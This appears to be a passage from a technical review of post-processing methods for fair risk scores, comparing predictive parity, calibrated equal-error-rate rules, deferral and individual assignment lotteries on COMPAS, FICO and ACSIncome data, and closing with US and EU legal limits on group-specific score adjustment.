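where $f$ is the original prediction, $\pi_s$ is group $s$'s share of the population and $z_m$ is a threshold. The number $\lambda_{s,m}$ works like a toll that members of group $s$ pay for a score at or below that threshold. With a single threshold and a positive toll, a person whose prediction lies a distance $d$ below the threshold is better off just above it if $\pi_s d^2 < \lambda$. If $\pi_s = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, everyone in the group within 0.1 below the threshold moves up to the first grid value above it, and everyone else keeps their score, up to rounding to the grid. A negative toll pulls people down in the same way.

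Finding the right tolls is a convex problem, which avoids the difficulty that MFOpt faces. The calculation uses people's predictions and groups but not their outcomes, so a designer can use records whose outcomes are still unknown. The expected violation shrinks with the number $N$ of such records, roughly as $1/\sqrt{N} + K^2/N$ for a grid of $K$ values. Charpentier and colleagues recommend a $K$ near the cube root of $N$, the same growth rate that theory suggests for the number of bins.

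The method was tested on simulated data and on records of 1,994 US communities, grouped by their share of African-American residents, where the task is to predict the violent crime rate. Constraints at a few thresholds typically move predictions less far from their original values than matching the whole distribution across groups does. This distance resembles MFOpt's objective and is not a direct measure of accuracy.

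Unlike MFOpt, the method does not need a lottery, apart from a little random noise to break ties. It cannot enforce predictive rate parity, and tends to disturb that parity near the thresholds. People lifted to just above a threshold have lower risk than those who were already there, so the group's outcome rate at that score falls. Charpentier and colleagues warn that calibration or ranking may change near thresholds, and that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere on the scale.

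## Turning bins into a yes-or-no decision

Many decisions based on a risk score are yes-or-no, such as whether to detain a defendant or grant a loan. The simplest rule selects everyone above one cut-off. If the scores are calibrated and both kinds of error count equally, a cut-off of 0.5 for every group is also the most accurate rule. It still usually violates predictive parity, because it sorts people into two very coarse bins.

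### Why one cut-off is not enough

When scores are calibrated within a group, the outcome rate among those selected equals their average score. Two groups with the same cut-off therefore have the same outcome rate only if their scores above it have the same average, and calibration doesn't ensure that. The scores below come from a small test case by Benger and Ligett, with two groups of equal size.

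| | Scores, with the share of the group at each | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 (15%), 0.7 (15%), 0.5 (30%), 0.2 (30%), 0.1 (10%) | 46.0% |
| Group 2 | 0.85 (40%), 0.3 (45%), 0.12 (15%) | 49.3% |

A cut-off of 0.6 selects 30 percent of group 1, with an average score of 0.80, and 40 percent of group 2, all with a score of 0.85. Among the people rejected, the outcome rate is 0.314 in group 1 and 0.255 in group 2. So even though every score matches the actual outcome rate, the risk among those selected and among those rejected differs between the groups.

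Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove that for some calibrated scores, a shared cut-off gives groups equal outcome rates among the selected only if it selects nobody below the highest score. If the groups have the same set of possible scores, separate cut-offs can equalize the rates among the selected or among the rejected, but usually not both, because each group has one cut-off to adjust and parity sets two conditions. Equal base rates don't solve the problem. In their counterexample, both groups have a base rate of one half, but one group's scores cluster near the middle of the scale. Raising that group's cut-off increases the rate among its selected members, but also leaves more people with the outcome among its rejected members.

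Requiring parity only among the selected can force a designer to reject the people with the highest scores. If a group has a base rate of 80 percent and the common rate among the selected has to be 60 percent, selecting the highest scores first can't meet this requirement, because it always gives a rate of at least 80 percent. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, show that rejecting the highest scorers can be the best rule for a decision-maker who must satisfy this parity. Requiring equal rates among the rejected as well rules this out, provided the selected have a higher rate than the rejected, because a group's base rate always lies between the two.

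### The pairs of rates a group can reach

Benger and Ligett (ICML 2026) solve the problem exactly for any finite set of group-calibrated scores. For a group with base rate $\pi$, let $\mu$ be the share selected, $p$ the outcome rate among the selected and $q$ the rate among the rejected. These satisfy the identity from the first section, $\pi = \mu p + (1-\mu) q$. For a fixed share $\mu$, a higher $p$ therefore means a lower $q$, and the best rule has the highest possible $p$.

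That rule takes people from the highest score down until it has selected a share $\mu$. If only part of the last bin fits, a lottery picks people from it. Let the scores in descending order be $s_1, s_2, \dots$, held by shares $P_1, P_2, \dots$ of the group, and let $k$ be the last bin used. Then

$$p^*(\mu) = s_k + \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i<k} P_i\,(s_i - s_k), \qquad q^*(\mu) = \frac{\pi - \mu\, p^*(\mu)}{1-\mu} .$$

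As $\mu$ goes from 0 to 1, these best pairs trace a curve. Its corners are plain cut-offs, and the points between them require randomizing the decisions in one bin. The table lists the corners for the two groups.

| Rule | Share selected | Rate among selected | Rate among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 0.9 and above | 15% | 0.900 | 0.382 |
| Group 1, 0.7 and above | 30% | 0.800 | 0.314 |
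| Group 1, 0.5 and above | 60% | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Group 1, 0.2 and above | 90% | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Group 2, 0.85 only | 40% | 0.850 | 0.255 |
| Group 2, 0.3 and above | 85% | 0.559 | 0.120 |

The designer can also reach less extreme pairs for a group by applying the best rule for a share $\mu$ with probability $\eta$, and otherwise selecting the person with probability $\mu$ regardless of score. The share selected stays the same, and as $\eta$ falls the pair moves in a straight line towards $(\pi, \pi)$, where the decision carries no information. The attainable region is the area between the curve and that point.

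### The overlap of two groups' regions

Predictive parity requires the same pair $(p, q)$ in both groups, so the pair must lie in both groups' regions. For a given $p$, each group has a lowest achievable $q$, and the larger of the two is the lowest $q$ that both groups can reach. As $p$ varies, these common values form the edge of the overlap.

Take $p = 0.80$. Group 1 reaches this rate by selecting everyone at 0.7 and above, which gives $q = 0.314$. Group 2 has to go into its bin at 0.3, so the formula becomes

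$$0.80 = 0.3 + \frac{0.4 \times 0.55}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = 0.44, \qquad q = \frac{0.493 - 0.44 \times 0.80}{0.56} = 0.252 .$$

The larger value is 0.314, so the edge point is $(0.80, 0.314)$. Group 1 reaches it with a plain cut-off. Group 2 could do better, so the designer has to make its rule worse. By the identity, group 2 must select a share of $(0.493 - 0.314)/(0.80 - 0.314) = 0.368$. The best rate for that share is 0.85, so the designer needs $\eta = (0.80-0.493)/(0.85-0.493) = 0.86$. Under the resulting rule, a member of group 2 with a score of 0.85 has an 84 percent chance of selection, and everyone else in the group has a 5 percent chance.

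Almost every point on the edge likewise lies on one group's curve and strictly inside the other group's region, where a cut-off would separate people too well. Both groups can use cut-offs only where their curves cross. Baumann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for continuous scores. Predictive parity needs rules more complex than cut-offs, and it treats people unfairly within every group but one, in the sense that someone with a lower chance of the outcome is selected ahead of someone with a higher chance. Here, a person at 0.12 may be selected while a person at 0.85 is not. The designer can limit this somewhat. Selecting 84 percent of the people at 0.85 and 7 percent of those at 0.3 gives the same two rates without selecting anyone at 0.12.

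However the designer weights the two kinds of error, the best rule lies on the edge, because for a fixed overall share selected, a higher $p$ always gives a lower loss. Benger and Ligett's algorithm therefore searches along the edge. It splits the range of $p$ at every corner of either curve, so that each curve has a single formula within each interval. The curves can cross at most twice in an interval, and solving a quadratic equation gives the crossings. Between crossings, one group's curve forms the edge, and solving a second quadratic equation gives the point where the expected loss is lowest.

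In the example, the most accurate pair is $(0.80, 0.314)$, with an accuracy of 72.4 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the shared cut-off of 0.6. Achieving parity this way doesn't change group 1's decisions, so the whole loss comes from group 2, where accuracy drops from 78.7 to 72.8 percent.

With two groups, the regions overlap if and only if the highest score in the group with the lower base rate is above the other group's base rate, and the lowest score in the group with the higher base rate is below the other group's base rate. With more groups, all the regions must overlap at once, which becomes less likely as the number of groups grows.

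The groups don't need to share any scores, so a designer who only needs a yes-or-no decision can apply the method directly to each group's calibrated scores. Re-sorting people into common bins first cannot help, because any rule based on the new bins is also a randomized rule based on the old scores. If no score has a calibration error above $\varepsilon$, neither parity gap can exceed $2\varepsilon$. When Benger and Ligett added random errors of up to 0.10 to the scores in the example, the gaps were typically well below this limit.

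### What exact predictive parity costs

Benger and Ligett tested the method on three datasets: FICO, COMPAS and ACSIncome for California. FICO scores measure creditworthiness in the US, and the outcome in that dataset is that the borrower does not default. The groups are white and Black people for FICO and COMPAS, and men and women for ACSIncome. Where a cell has two numbers, they follow the order in which the groups are named here.

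| | FICO | COMPAS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unconstrained | 0.8819 | 0.6629 | 0.8190 |
| Accuracy, predictive parity | 0.8676 | 0.6563 | 0.8167 |
| Rate among selected, unconstrained | 0.910 / 0.785 | 0.661 / 0.681 | 0.796 / 0.760 |
| Rate among selected, predictive parity | 0.912 | 0.645 | 0.776 / 0.777 |
| Rate among rejected, unconstrained | 0.198 / 0.129 | 0.327 / 0.362 | 0.173 / 0.140 |
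| Rate among rejected, predictive parity | 0.235 | 0.335 | 0.155 / 0.155 |

Parity lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on FICO, 0.7 on COMPAS and 0.2 on ACSIncome. Only the ACSIncome figures come from held-out data, averaged over 100 random splits. The COMPAS figures use the pooled decile rates described earlier, so they illustrate the method but don't predict its accuracy on new defendants. The ACSIncome baseline applies a threshold of 0.5 to uncalibrated scores. A calibrated baseline might be slightly more accurate, which would make the true loss in accuracy slightly larger.

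The rates also show who gains and who loses. By the identity, if both of a group's rates rise while its base rate stays the same, the rule must select fewer of its members. On FICO, both rates rise for Black borrowers, so fewer of them get loans, and the share of rejected Black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13 to 23 percent. On ACSIncome, the rule predicts a high income for fewer women and more men. On COMPAS, both rates fall for Black defendants, so the rule labels more of them high-risk. It selects every Black defendant in decile 5 or above, although fewer than half of the people in decile 5 reoffend.

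The identity also gives the size of the difference in selection:

$$\mu_2 - \mu_1 = \frac{\pi_2 - \pi_1}{p - q} .$$

For COMPAS, $p - q$ is 0.31, so a 10-point difference in base rates becomes a 32-point difference in the share labelled high-risk. Predictive parity widens the demographic gap more when the decision is less informative.

The optimal COMPAS rule requires a lottery for white defendants. The nearest cut-off without a lottery is decile 6. Using decile 6 for white defendants and decile 5 for Black defendants would leave gaps of about 0.02 among the selected and 0.01 among the rejected, compared with 0.02 and 0.035 for a shared cut-off. A designer who cannot defend a lottery in court might accept these separate cut-offs.

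Benger and Ligett also search the same edge for the rule that comes closest to equalized odds. They measure closeness by the average distance between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates. On COMPAS, this rule has a true positive rate of 0.681 and a false positive rate of 0.362. These are the unconstrained rates for Black defendants, so the rule changes only decisions about white defendants. Its accuracy is 0.6526, a loss of 1.0 point instead of 0.7. On FICO, the corresponding rule has an accuracy of 0.8659.

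### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated within each group and the decision to have the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in every group. The impossibility theorems don't apply, because they concern a single output that has to meet both conditions.

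The same cut-off $c$ applies to everyone and follows from the decision-maker's costs. If a false positive costs $k$ times as much as a false negative, $c = k/(k+1)$. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a decision rule can come from a calibrated score with cut-off $c$ exactly when, in each group, the outcome rate is at least $c$ among the selected and below $c$ among the rejected. The condition is necessary because calibration makes the outcome rate among the selected equal to their average score, which is at least $c$, and the same reasoning applies to the rejected. It is sufficient because the designer can score all selected members of a group at the outcome rate among them, and do the same for the rejected.

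The odds formula from the first section turns these limits into conditions on $t$ and $f$. Let $o_L$ and $o_H$ be the base-rate odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, of the groups with the lower and the higher base rate, and let $r = c/(1-c)$. The rates have to satisfy

$$\frac{t}{f} \ge \frac{r}{o_L}, \qquad \frac{1-f}{1-t} > \frac{o_H}{r} .$$

The lower group sets the limit for the selected, and the higher group sets it for the rejected. The pair $(f, t)$ must also be attainable in both groups. A group's *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off, and a designer can use lotteries to reach any point between this curve and the diagonal.

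Reich and Vijaykumar reduce all this to a single check. The two conditions hold with equality at the point

$$\hat t = \frac{o_H - r}{o_H - o_L}, \qquad \hat f = \hat t\,\frac{o_L}{r} .$$

A solution exists if both ROC curves pass above this point, or if $\hat f$ is at most 0 or at least 1. The second case occurs when the cut-off doesn't lie between the two base rates, and the solution may then be the useless one that selects nobody or everybody.

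In the three-bin example used earlier to illustrate a single move between bins, the base rates are 30 percent in group 1 and 45 percent in group 2. With a cut-off of 0.40, the point is $\hat f = 0.25$ and $\hat t = 0.39$. At a false positive rate of 0.25, the two groups' curves reach 0.57 and 0.54, both well above 0.39, so the check succeeds. One solution is $f = 0.25$ and $t = 0.50$ in both groups. The outcome rates in groups 1 and 2 are then 46 and 62 percent among the selected, and 22 and 35 percent among the rejected. All four rates are on the correct side of 0.40. But a yes corresponds to a very different risk in each group, so predictive parity fails badly.

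The algorithm first finds the pair $(f, t)$ with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the conditions. It then solves a linear program for each group to move people between score values, with as little squared movement as possible, so that the new scores are calibrated and give the target rates at the cut-off. Like MFOpt, it uses a transition matrix, but it avoids MFOpt's non-convexity because it fixes each new score value in advance, which makes the condition on that value's outcome rate linear.

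On COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar converted the deciles to probabilities and set the cut-off at 0.54, the lowest score ProPublica counted as high-risk. The new scores were calibrated for both Black and white defendants, and the decisions had equal error rates. The cut-off is above both groups' base rates in ProPublica's two-year file (51 and 39 percent), so the check was certain to succeed.

A lending example gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. Reich and Vijaykumar used a US Census Bureau survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared people educated beyond secondary school with everyone else. A bad loan cost ten times as much as a missed good one, so the cut-off was about 0.9. They equalized only the true positive rates. In the table, the more educated group comes first.

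| Scores | Lender's loss | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 |
| All features, calibrated with equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 |
| Sensitive features left out, most accurate | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 |

Requiring equal true positive rates raises the lender's loss by 3 percent, and also requiring calibrated scores does not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, a common attempt at fairness, costs the lender more and gives fewer loans to people in both groups who would have repaid them. However, the equal-rate rule also approves more people in the less educated group who then default, which raises that group's false positive rate from 0.255 to 0.339.

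The designer has to know the cut-off in advance. If the designer knows only a range, the algorithm can keep every score out of that range, so any cut-off within it gives the same decisions. This leaves fewer solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

### Choosing target error rates first

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) also works with error rates, but it allows tolerances and can combine several parities. Its method chooses a target $(f, t)$ for each group from the *convex hull* of the group's ROC curve, which is the area reachable by mixing cut-offs, and then builds a rule that achieves it.

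Demographic parity and equal error rates are linear in $t$ and $f$. The outcome rate among the selected is a ratio, $\pi t / (\pi t + (1-\pi) f)$, which creates the same difficulty as in MFOpt. Jiang and Dobriban's solution is to guess a central value $v$ and require each group's rate to be within $\delta/2$ of it, so that no two groups differ by more than $\delta$. For a fixed $v$, the upper limit becomes

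$$\pi t \le \left(v + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\big(\pi t + (1-\pi) f\big),$$

which is linear, and so is the lower limit. A linear program finds the best targets for that $v$, and the designer repeats this for a grid of values. The search is short because there is only one number to guess for each parity on outcome rates, whereas MFOpt has to determine an outcome rate for every bin and group.

To hit a target, the designer mixes a cut-off rule with a weighted coin. The target in the three-bin example is $f = 0.25$ and $t = 0.50$. In group 1, selecting the whole high bin and 49 percent of the medium bin gives $f = 0.25$ and $t = 0.57$. If a coin that comes up yes a quarter of the time then replaces the decision for a random 22 percent of the group, $f$ stays the same and $t$ falls to 0.50. Group 2 needs the coin for only 13 percent of its members, because the group's curve is lower. Many mixtures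 give the same rates, and Jiang and Dobriban choose the one that changes the fewest decisions. In their tests, this approach kept closer to the tolerances than MFOpt with two bins.

Their "predictive parity" requires equal outcome rates only among the selected. When they required it on COMPAS together with demographic parity and equal error rates, all within 0.05, the gap in outcome rates among the rejected grew from 0.03 to 0.15. They therefore tested five groups on ACSIncome, requiring equal true positive rates and equal outcome rates among both the selected and the rejected, all within 0.10. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in selection rates doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. Even a rule fitted to the test labels reached only 0.57, so the loss comes from the constraints and not from a poor search. These decisions are less accurate than always guessing the more common answer, which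 is right about 63 percent of the time on the national data. Exact predictive parity between two groups lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the California data. Adding equal true positive rates and three more groups lowered it by about a hundred times as much, even with loose tolerances.

### Deferring some decisions

If the groups' regions don't overlap, no rule that decides every case can satisfy predictive parity while selecting some people and rejecting others in each group. Canetti and colleagues let the rule defer some cases to someone else, such as a parole board or a doctor with a better test. Suppose 60, 30 and 10 percent of one group have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and 10, 30 and 60 percent of the other have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The first group's highest score, 0.4, is below the second group's base rate of 0.68, so no such rule exists. The designer can defer everyone at 0.1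 and 0.9, and enough people at 0.2 and 0.4 to leave 10 percent of each group at each of these two scores. The remaining people have the same score distribution in both groups, so any shared cut-off equalizes both outcome rates and both error rates among them. However, the rule then decides only 20 percent of cases. If the groups have no scores in common, this method cannot decide any cases.

On the COMPAS deciles, the groups overlap far more. Deferring an equal share of Black and white defendants, or only white defendants, leaves about 25 percent of cases undecided. Deferring only Black defendants leaves 36 percent undecided. Most of the deferred defendants are at the ends of the scale, where the score is most informative. Canetti and colleagues also tested a rule that sets two cut-offs for each group and defers the people between them. This rule defers fewer than 20 percent of cases, all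 in the middle of the scale, and approximately equalizes the outcome rates, though not the error rates. But its cut-offs are much stricter for Black defendants.

Parity among the decided cases doesn't guarantee parity for everyone, because the deferred cases still need decisions. The impossibility results apply to the two stages together, so when base rates differ, the whole process cannot equalize both outcome rates and both error rates. Canetti and colleagues suggest that one might still defend the process as procedurally fair if the second decision-maker never errs, but that is not a statistical guarantee. Deferral can also harm defendants, who may stay in jail until the next hearing.

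### Which method fits which situation

Benger and Ligett's method suits cases where people act on the yes or no alone and need it to mean the same thing for every group, such as when an official sees only a "high-risk" flag. It works best with two groups and well-calibrated scores, and the designer must be able to use group membership and lotteries. Before adopting it, the designer should check how selection rates change, since the change disadvantaged Black people or women on all three datasets.

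Reich and Vijaykumar's method is a better choice when the people subject to the decision are the ones harmed by errors, the decision-maker sees the score itself, and the cut-off is stable. Medical tests and loans can meet these conditions. If several parities must each hold within a tolerance, or there are more than two groups, Jiang and Dobriban's method is the most flexible, and running it first shows whether the combination can be met with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Deferral makes sense only when the second decision-maker is clearly more accurate and the wait does little harm, conditions that a further blood test can meet more easily than a second bail hearing.

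## Assigning individual people to the new bins

A solved transition matrix fixes what share of a bin's members should go to each new bin, but not which people should go.

### Three assignment rules

The simplest rule is a lottery. Each person gets a random draw, with the transition probabilities $x_{bb'}^{[g]}$ for their group $g$ and old bin $b$ as the odds. The draw treats everyone in a bin as identical and discards their exact scores. Hsu and colleagues recommend a further step, which they take from *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020). After the draw, the person keeps the same relative position inside the new bin. If the old bin runs from $a_l$ to $a_u$ and the new one from $b'_l$ to $b'_u$, a score $s$ becomes

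$$s'_{b'} = b'_l + \frac{s-a_l}{a_u-a_l}\,(b'_u-b'_l) .$$

The third rule has no lottery. It averages the interpolated scores over all the bins the person could have reached:

$$s' = \sum_{b'} x_{bb'}^{[g]}\, s'_{b'} .$$

Suppose two members of the same group score 0.62 and 0.68. Both are in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, and under the matrix, 75 percent of that bin stays in place and 25 percent moves to the bin from 0.4 to 0.5.

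| Rule | Person at 0.62 | Person at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | old bin (75%) or 0.4–0.5 bin (25%) | old bin (75%) or 0.4–0.5 bin (25%) |
| Draw, then interpolation | 0.62 (75%) or 0.42 (25%) | 0.68 (75%) or 0.48 (25%) |
| Expected score | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Under either lottery, there is a 19 percent chance that the person at 0.62 stays and the person at 0.68 drops below them. Interpolation preserves order only among people who start in the same bin and draw the same new bin.

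The expected score always preserves order within an old bin, and it gives equal scores to group members who started with equal scores. It can still reverse the order of people in neighbouring bins. If everyone in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 stays there, a person at 0.59 keeps that score and now ranks above the person whose score fell from 0.62 to 0.57.

Using the expected score also puts people in different bins from the ones the matrix specifies. In the example, the lower half of the old bin ends up between 0.55 and 0.6, in a bin to which the matrix assigns nobody, and the upper half stays. Nobody reaches the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, which should have received a quarter of the people in the old bin. The solver checked its parity constraints against the planned assignments, so the designer would have to measure every gap again.

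The two lotteries satisfy the constraints on average, but the shares vary around the plan in any single draw. The best plan is usually exactly at the tolerance, so even a small deviation can violate the constraint. In the three-bin example solved by hand earlier, the plan moves a ninth of group 2's low bin up and a sixth of group 1's high bin down. The gaps in outcome rates are then 0.05 in both the low and the medium bin, the most the constraint allows. A single draw exceeds 0.05 in at least one bin more than four times in five, though usually by less than 0.01. The designer can solve for a stricter tolerance to leave a margin for this variation. When many people are assigned at once, the designer can also shuffle each bin's members and move exactly the planned number. That fixes the group shares, but the outcomes of the people who move still vary by chance.

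Hsu and colleagues use a procedure called expected assignment, which splits the counts in each old bin according to the matrix, as if fractions of people could move. It reproduces the solved plan on the fitting data and is the only procedure that satisfies the constraints exactly, but it does not assign individual people to bins. They used it for many of their test results because one random draw per data split may not represent average performance. An agency that sorts each person once gets the result of a single draw, with the extra variation.

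Interpolated scores look continuous, so a user may set a cut-off in the middle of a bin. Parity may fail there, because the constraints cover only whole bins and the two groups may be spread differently within a bin. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing* allows the position inside the new interval to come from any distribution. If that distribution is the same for both groups and ignores the original score, parity holds at every cut-off, but the order within the bin is lost. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) similarly warns that, with its own method, changing the threshold on the scores undoes the fairness, and the designer has to repeat the post-processing.

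### The objection from individual treatment

Under a lottery, two defendants with the same score and group can land in different bins by chance alone, one labelled medium risk and the other high risk. In the three-bin plan, two members of group 1's high bin have a 28 percent chance of ending up in different bins.

A second complaint is that moves in either direction can harm people. The plan moves 33 members of group 1 from the high bin to the medium bin, although 60 percent of people like them have the outcome. If the high bin brings help with insurance enrolment, they lose that help to bring two percentages closer together. If it brings detention, the plan instead harms the 33 members of group 2 who move up from the low bin.

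The designer can forbid moves in the harmful direction by setting their probabilities to zero. In the example, this one-way rule increases the number of people moved only from 66 to 75. With several parity constraints and tight tolerances, it may leave no solution.

### Replacing fixed odds with smooth curves

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examine the objection for yes-or-no decisions, as it applies to the standard method for equalized odds (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). That method sets two thresholds for each group, $t_0$ and $t_1$. Everyone below $t_0$ gets a no, everyone above $t_1$ gets a yes, and everyone in between gets a yes with the same probability $p$. Small and colleagues call this fixed randomization.

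They object that it ignores score differences between the thresholds and creates large jumps in probability at them. It also gives each group a value of $p$ that members of other groups can never have. Their COMPAS example divides defendants by race and sex and uses the tool's raw scores on a normalized scale. White men scoring from 24 up to 41 all have an 11.6 percent chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. At 41 the chance jumps to 100 percent.

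Their remedy replaces the flat step with a rising curve from 0 at $t_0$ to 1 at $t_1$. In its linear form, the curve has two straight pieces that meet at height $p$, at the point $\tau = t_0 + (1-p)(t_1-t_0)$:

$$\phi(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\dfrac{r-t_0}{t_1-t_0} & t_0 \le r < \tau \\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{t_1-r}{t_1-t_0} & \tau \le r < t_1 . \end{cases}$$

This choice of $\tau$ keeps the average of $\phi$ between the thresholds equal to $p$. The average is taken over score values, not people, so this choice alone does not preserve equalized odds unless people are spread evenly over the range. Small and colleagues therefore searched for new thresholds and a new $p$ for each type of curve. They also tried quadratic, cubic and fourth-order curves.

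For white men, the linear curve runs from 20 to 43 with $p = 0.194$. A man who scores 24 has a 4 percent chance of the high-risk label, and a man who scores 40 has a 46 percent chance. One additional point changes the chance by at most 18 percentage points, whereas under fixed randomization it could change the chance by 88. The table compares the two methods on COMPAS.

| Group | Lottery range, fixed | Chance of high-risk label, fixed | Lottery range, linear | Accuracy, fixed / linear | Equalized-odds gap, fixed / linear |
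|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 24–41 | 11.6% | 20–43 | 67.40% / 67.38% | 0.00024 / 0.00006 |
| White women | 7–37 | 4.8% | 27–42 | 67.60% / 67.57% | 0.00014 / 0.00012 |
| Black women | 35–58 | 93.0% | 23–42 | 67.55% / 67.56% | 0.00016 / 0.00005 |

Black men have a single cut-off at 48 and no lottery, because their ROC curve is the lowest at the chosen point and the other groups' rules must match it. The equalized-odds gap was 0.148 with the most accurate cut-off for each group. Both methods remove almost all of it at nearly the same accuracy, and the other curves do about as well.

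These gaps were almost certainly measured on the same records that Small and colleagues used to choose the thresholds. COMPAS is so small that chance alone would produce gaps of a hundredth or more on new data. The comparison is still informative about smoothing, since both methods had the same advantage.

Smoothing answers only part of the objection. People with similar scores now have similar chances, but the labels still depend on chance, so two white men who both score 40 may get different ones. The range of scores where labels are random shrinks for white women and widens for white men. Small and colleagues leave it to future work to find the curves that expose the fewest people to chance.

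The curves also do little for equal treatment across groups. Small and colleagues propose a condition called *equalized individual odds*, under which any chance of being labelled high-risk that is available to one group must be available at some score to every other group. They report that their solutions meet it, but the COMPAS solution cannot, because white men can have a 46 percent chance while Black men's chance is always 0 or 100 percent. A white man with a score of 45 is also certain to be labelled high-risk, while a Black man with the same score never is.

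The same idea carries over to a transition matrix. Two linear constraints would do most of the work, and neither adds to the non-convexity that makes MFOpt hard to solve:

$$\sum_{c\le b'} x_{(b+1)c}^{[g]} \le \sum_{c\le b'} x_{bc}^{[g]}, \qquad \big|x_{b(b+k)}^{[g]} - x_{(b+1)(b+1+k)}^{[g]}\big| \le \delta .$$

The left constraint ensures that people in a higher old bin are never more likely to land at or below any given new bin than people in the bin beneath. The right constraint limits how much the chance of moving $k$ bins can differ between neighbouring bins. MFOpt includes neither. Its rank-order constraint compares the outcome rates of whole bins, so a person can have worse odds than someone with a lower score.

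### Do the movement limits keep such cases few?

A defender of MFOpt can reply that its limits on movement make these cases rare. Hsu and colleagues present the limits as a way to control how far scores move, and a designer can read each person's odds directly from the matrix.

The settings in their experiments give a weaker guarantee than the reply suggests. They allow half the people in each bin to move by up to 12 of the 50 bins. If those people all move to one new bin, two people with the same score and group have a 50 percent chance of landing in different bins. If they spread evenly over the 24 bins within reach, the chance is 74 percent. Twelve equal-sized bins hold 24 percent of the population, so a person in the middle of the ranking could end up near the 74th percentile.

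An optimal plan uses less of this freedom because it minimizes total movement, and the reported objective values indicate roughly how much less. On COMPAS, the integer program's value is 3.13. The unit is probably bins or hundredths of the score, since no one can move more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is bins, the average defendant moves 3.13 bins, and with a limit of 12 bins per person, at least 26 percent of defendants must change bins. If it is hundredths and the bins are evenly spaced, the minimum is about 13 percent. For the six ACS tasks, the minimum is 8 to 20 percent if the unit is bins, or half that if it is hundredths. The actual shares are higher unless everyone who moves goes the full distance. On COMPAS, much of this movement probably corrects chance gaps, as the earlier calculation for 50 bins implies.

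The three-bin plan is less disruptive, moving 66 of 2,000 people, or 3 percent. But all 500 people in the two affected bins, a quarter of the population, face the lottery. The 66 is the relevant count if the objection is to being placed in the wrong bin, and the 500 if it is to having a label decided by chance.

A designer can tighten the limits, but parity may then be impossible. If only a tenth of each bin could move in the three-bin example, the gap in the medium bin could not fall below 0.062, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05.

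### Legal limits on group-specific assignment

Using a separate matrix for each group requires data on each person's group and treats people with equal scores differently based on group. Some laws forbid this.

In the United States, the clearest prohibition covers hiring. A provision that Congress added to the Civil Rights Act in 1991, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate. If a hiring score counts as such a test, the ban covers group-specific matrices, and its wording also covers calibrating each group separately.

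The ban applied to an earlier form of re-sorting. A report from the National Academies describes a job-referral system based on the General Aptitude Test Battery, in which each applicant received a percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70, and employers saw only the percentile. Ranking people within their own group produces exact demographic parity in every bin.

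US law also restricts the opposite policy of ignoring group differences. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971, reproduced by Justia), the Supreme Court held that the Act requires employers to remove unnecessary barriers that discriminate by race, even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. An employer therefore has reason to measure a test's effect on each group but cannot adjust the scores by group. The federal guidelines on selection procedures (in a 2008 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations) reflect this, with sections on recording impact by race, sex and ethnic group, on the "four-fifths rule" for comparing selection rates, and on considering alternative procedures. The ban on adjusting scores applies only to employment. Bail, lending and insurance fall under other laws, which a designer has to check separately.

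The European Union regulates the data used for the adjustment more than the adjustment itself. Its AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as race or health, to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that rule, Article 10(5), with the broader Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now also process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example.

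Six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit re-use of the data and pseudonymize it, control and document who has access, and keep it from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why the processing was necessary.

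Article 4a is in a chapter of the AI Act that already applies. The obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected to regulated products.

These conditions suit fitting a matrix and testing the result, which need sensitive data from a fixed sample for a limited time. Assignment is harder to justify, because the system needs the group of every new person for as long as it runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. Article 4a does not make clear whether such use counts as correction. It also permits only the processing of data, not treating people differently by race, so discrimination law still applies. Sex is not among the EU's special categories of data, so a matrix that differs by sex does not need Article 4a, but the same question arises under discrimination law.

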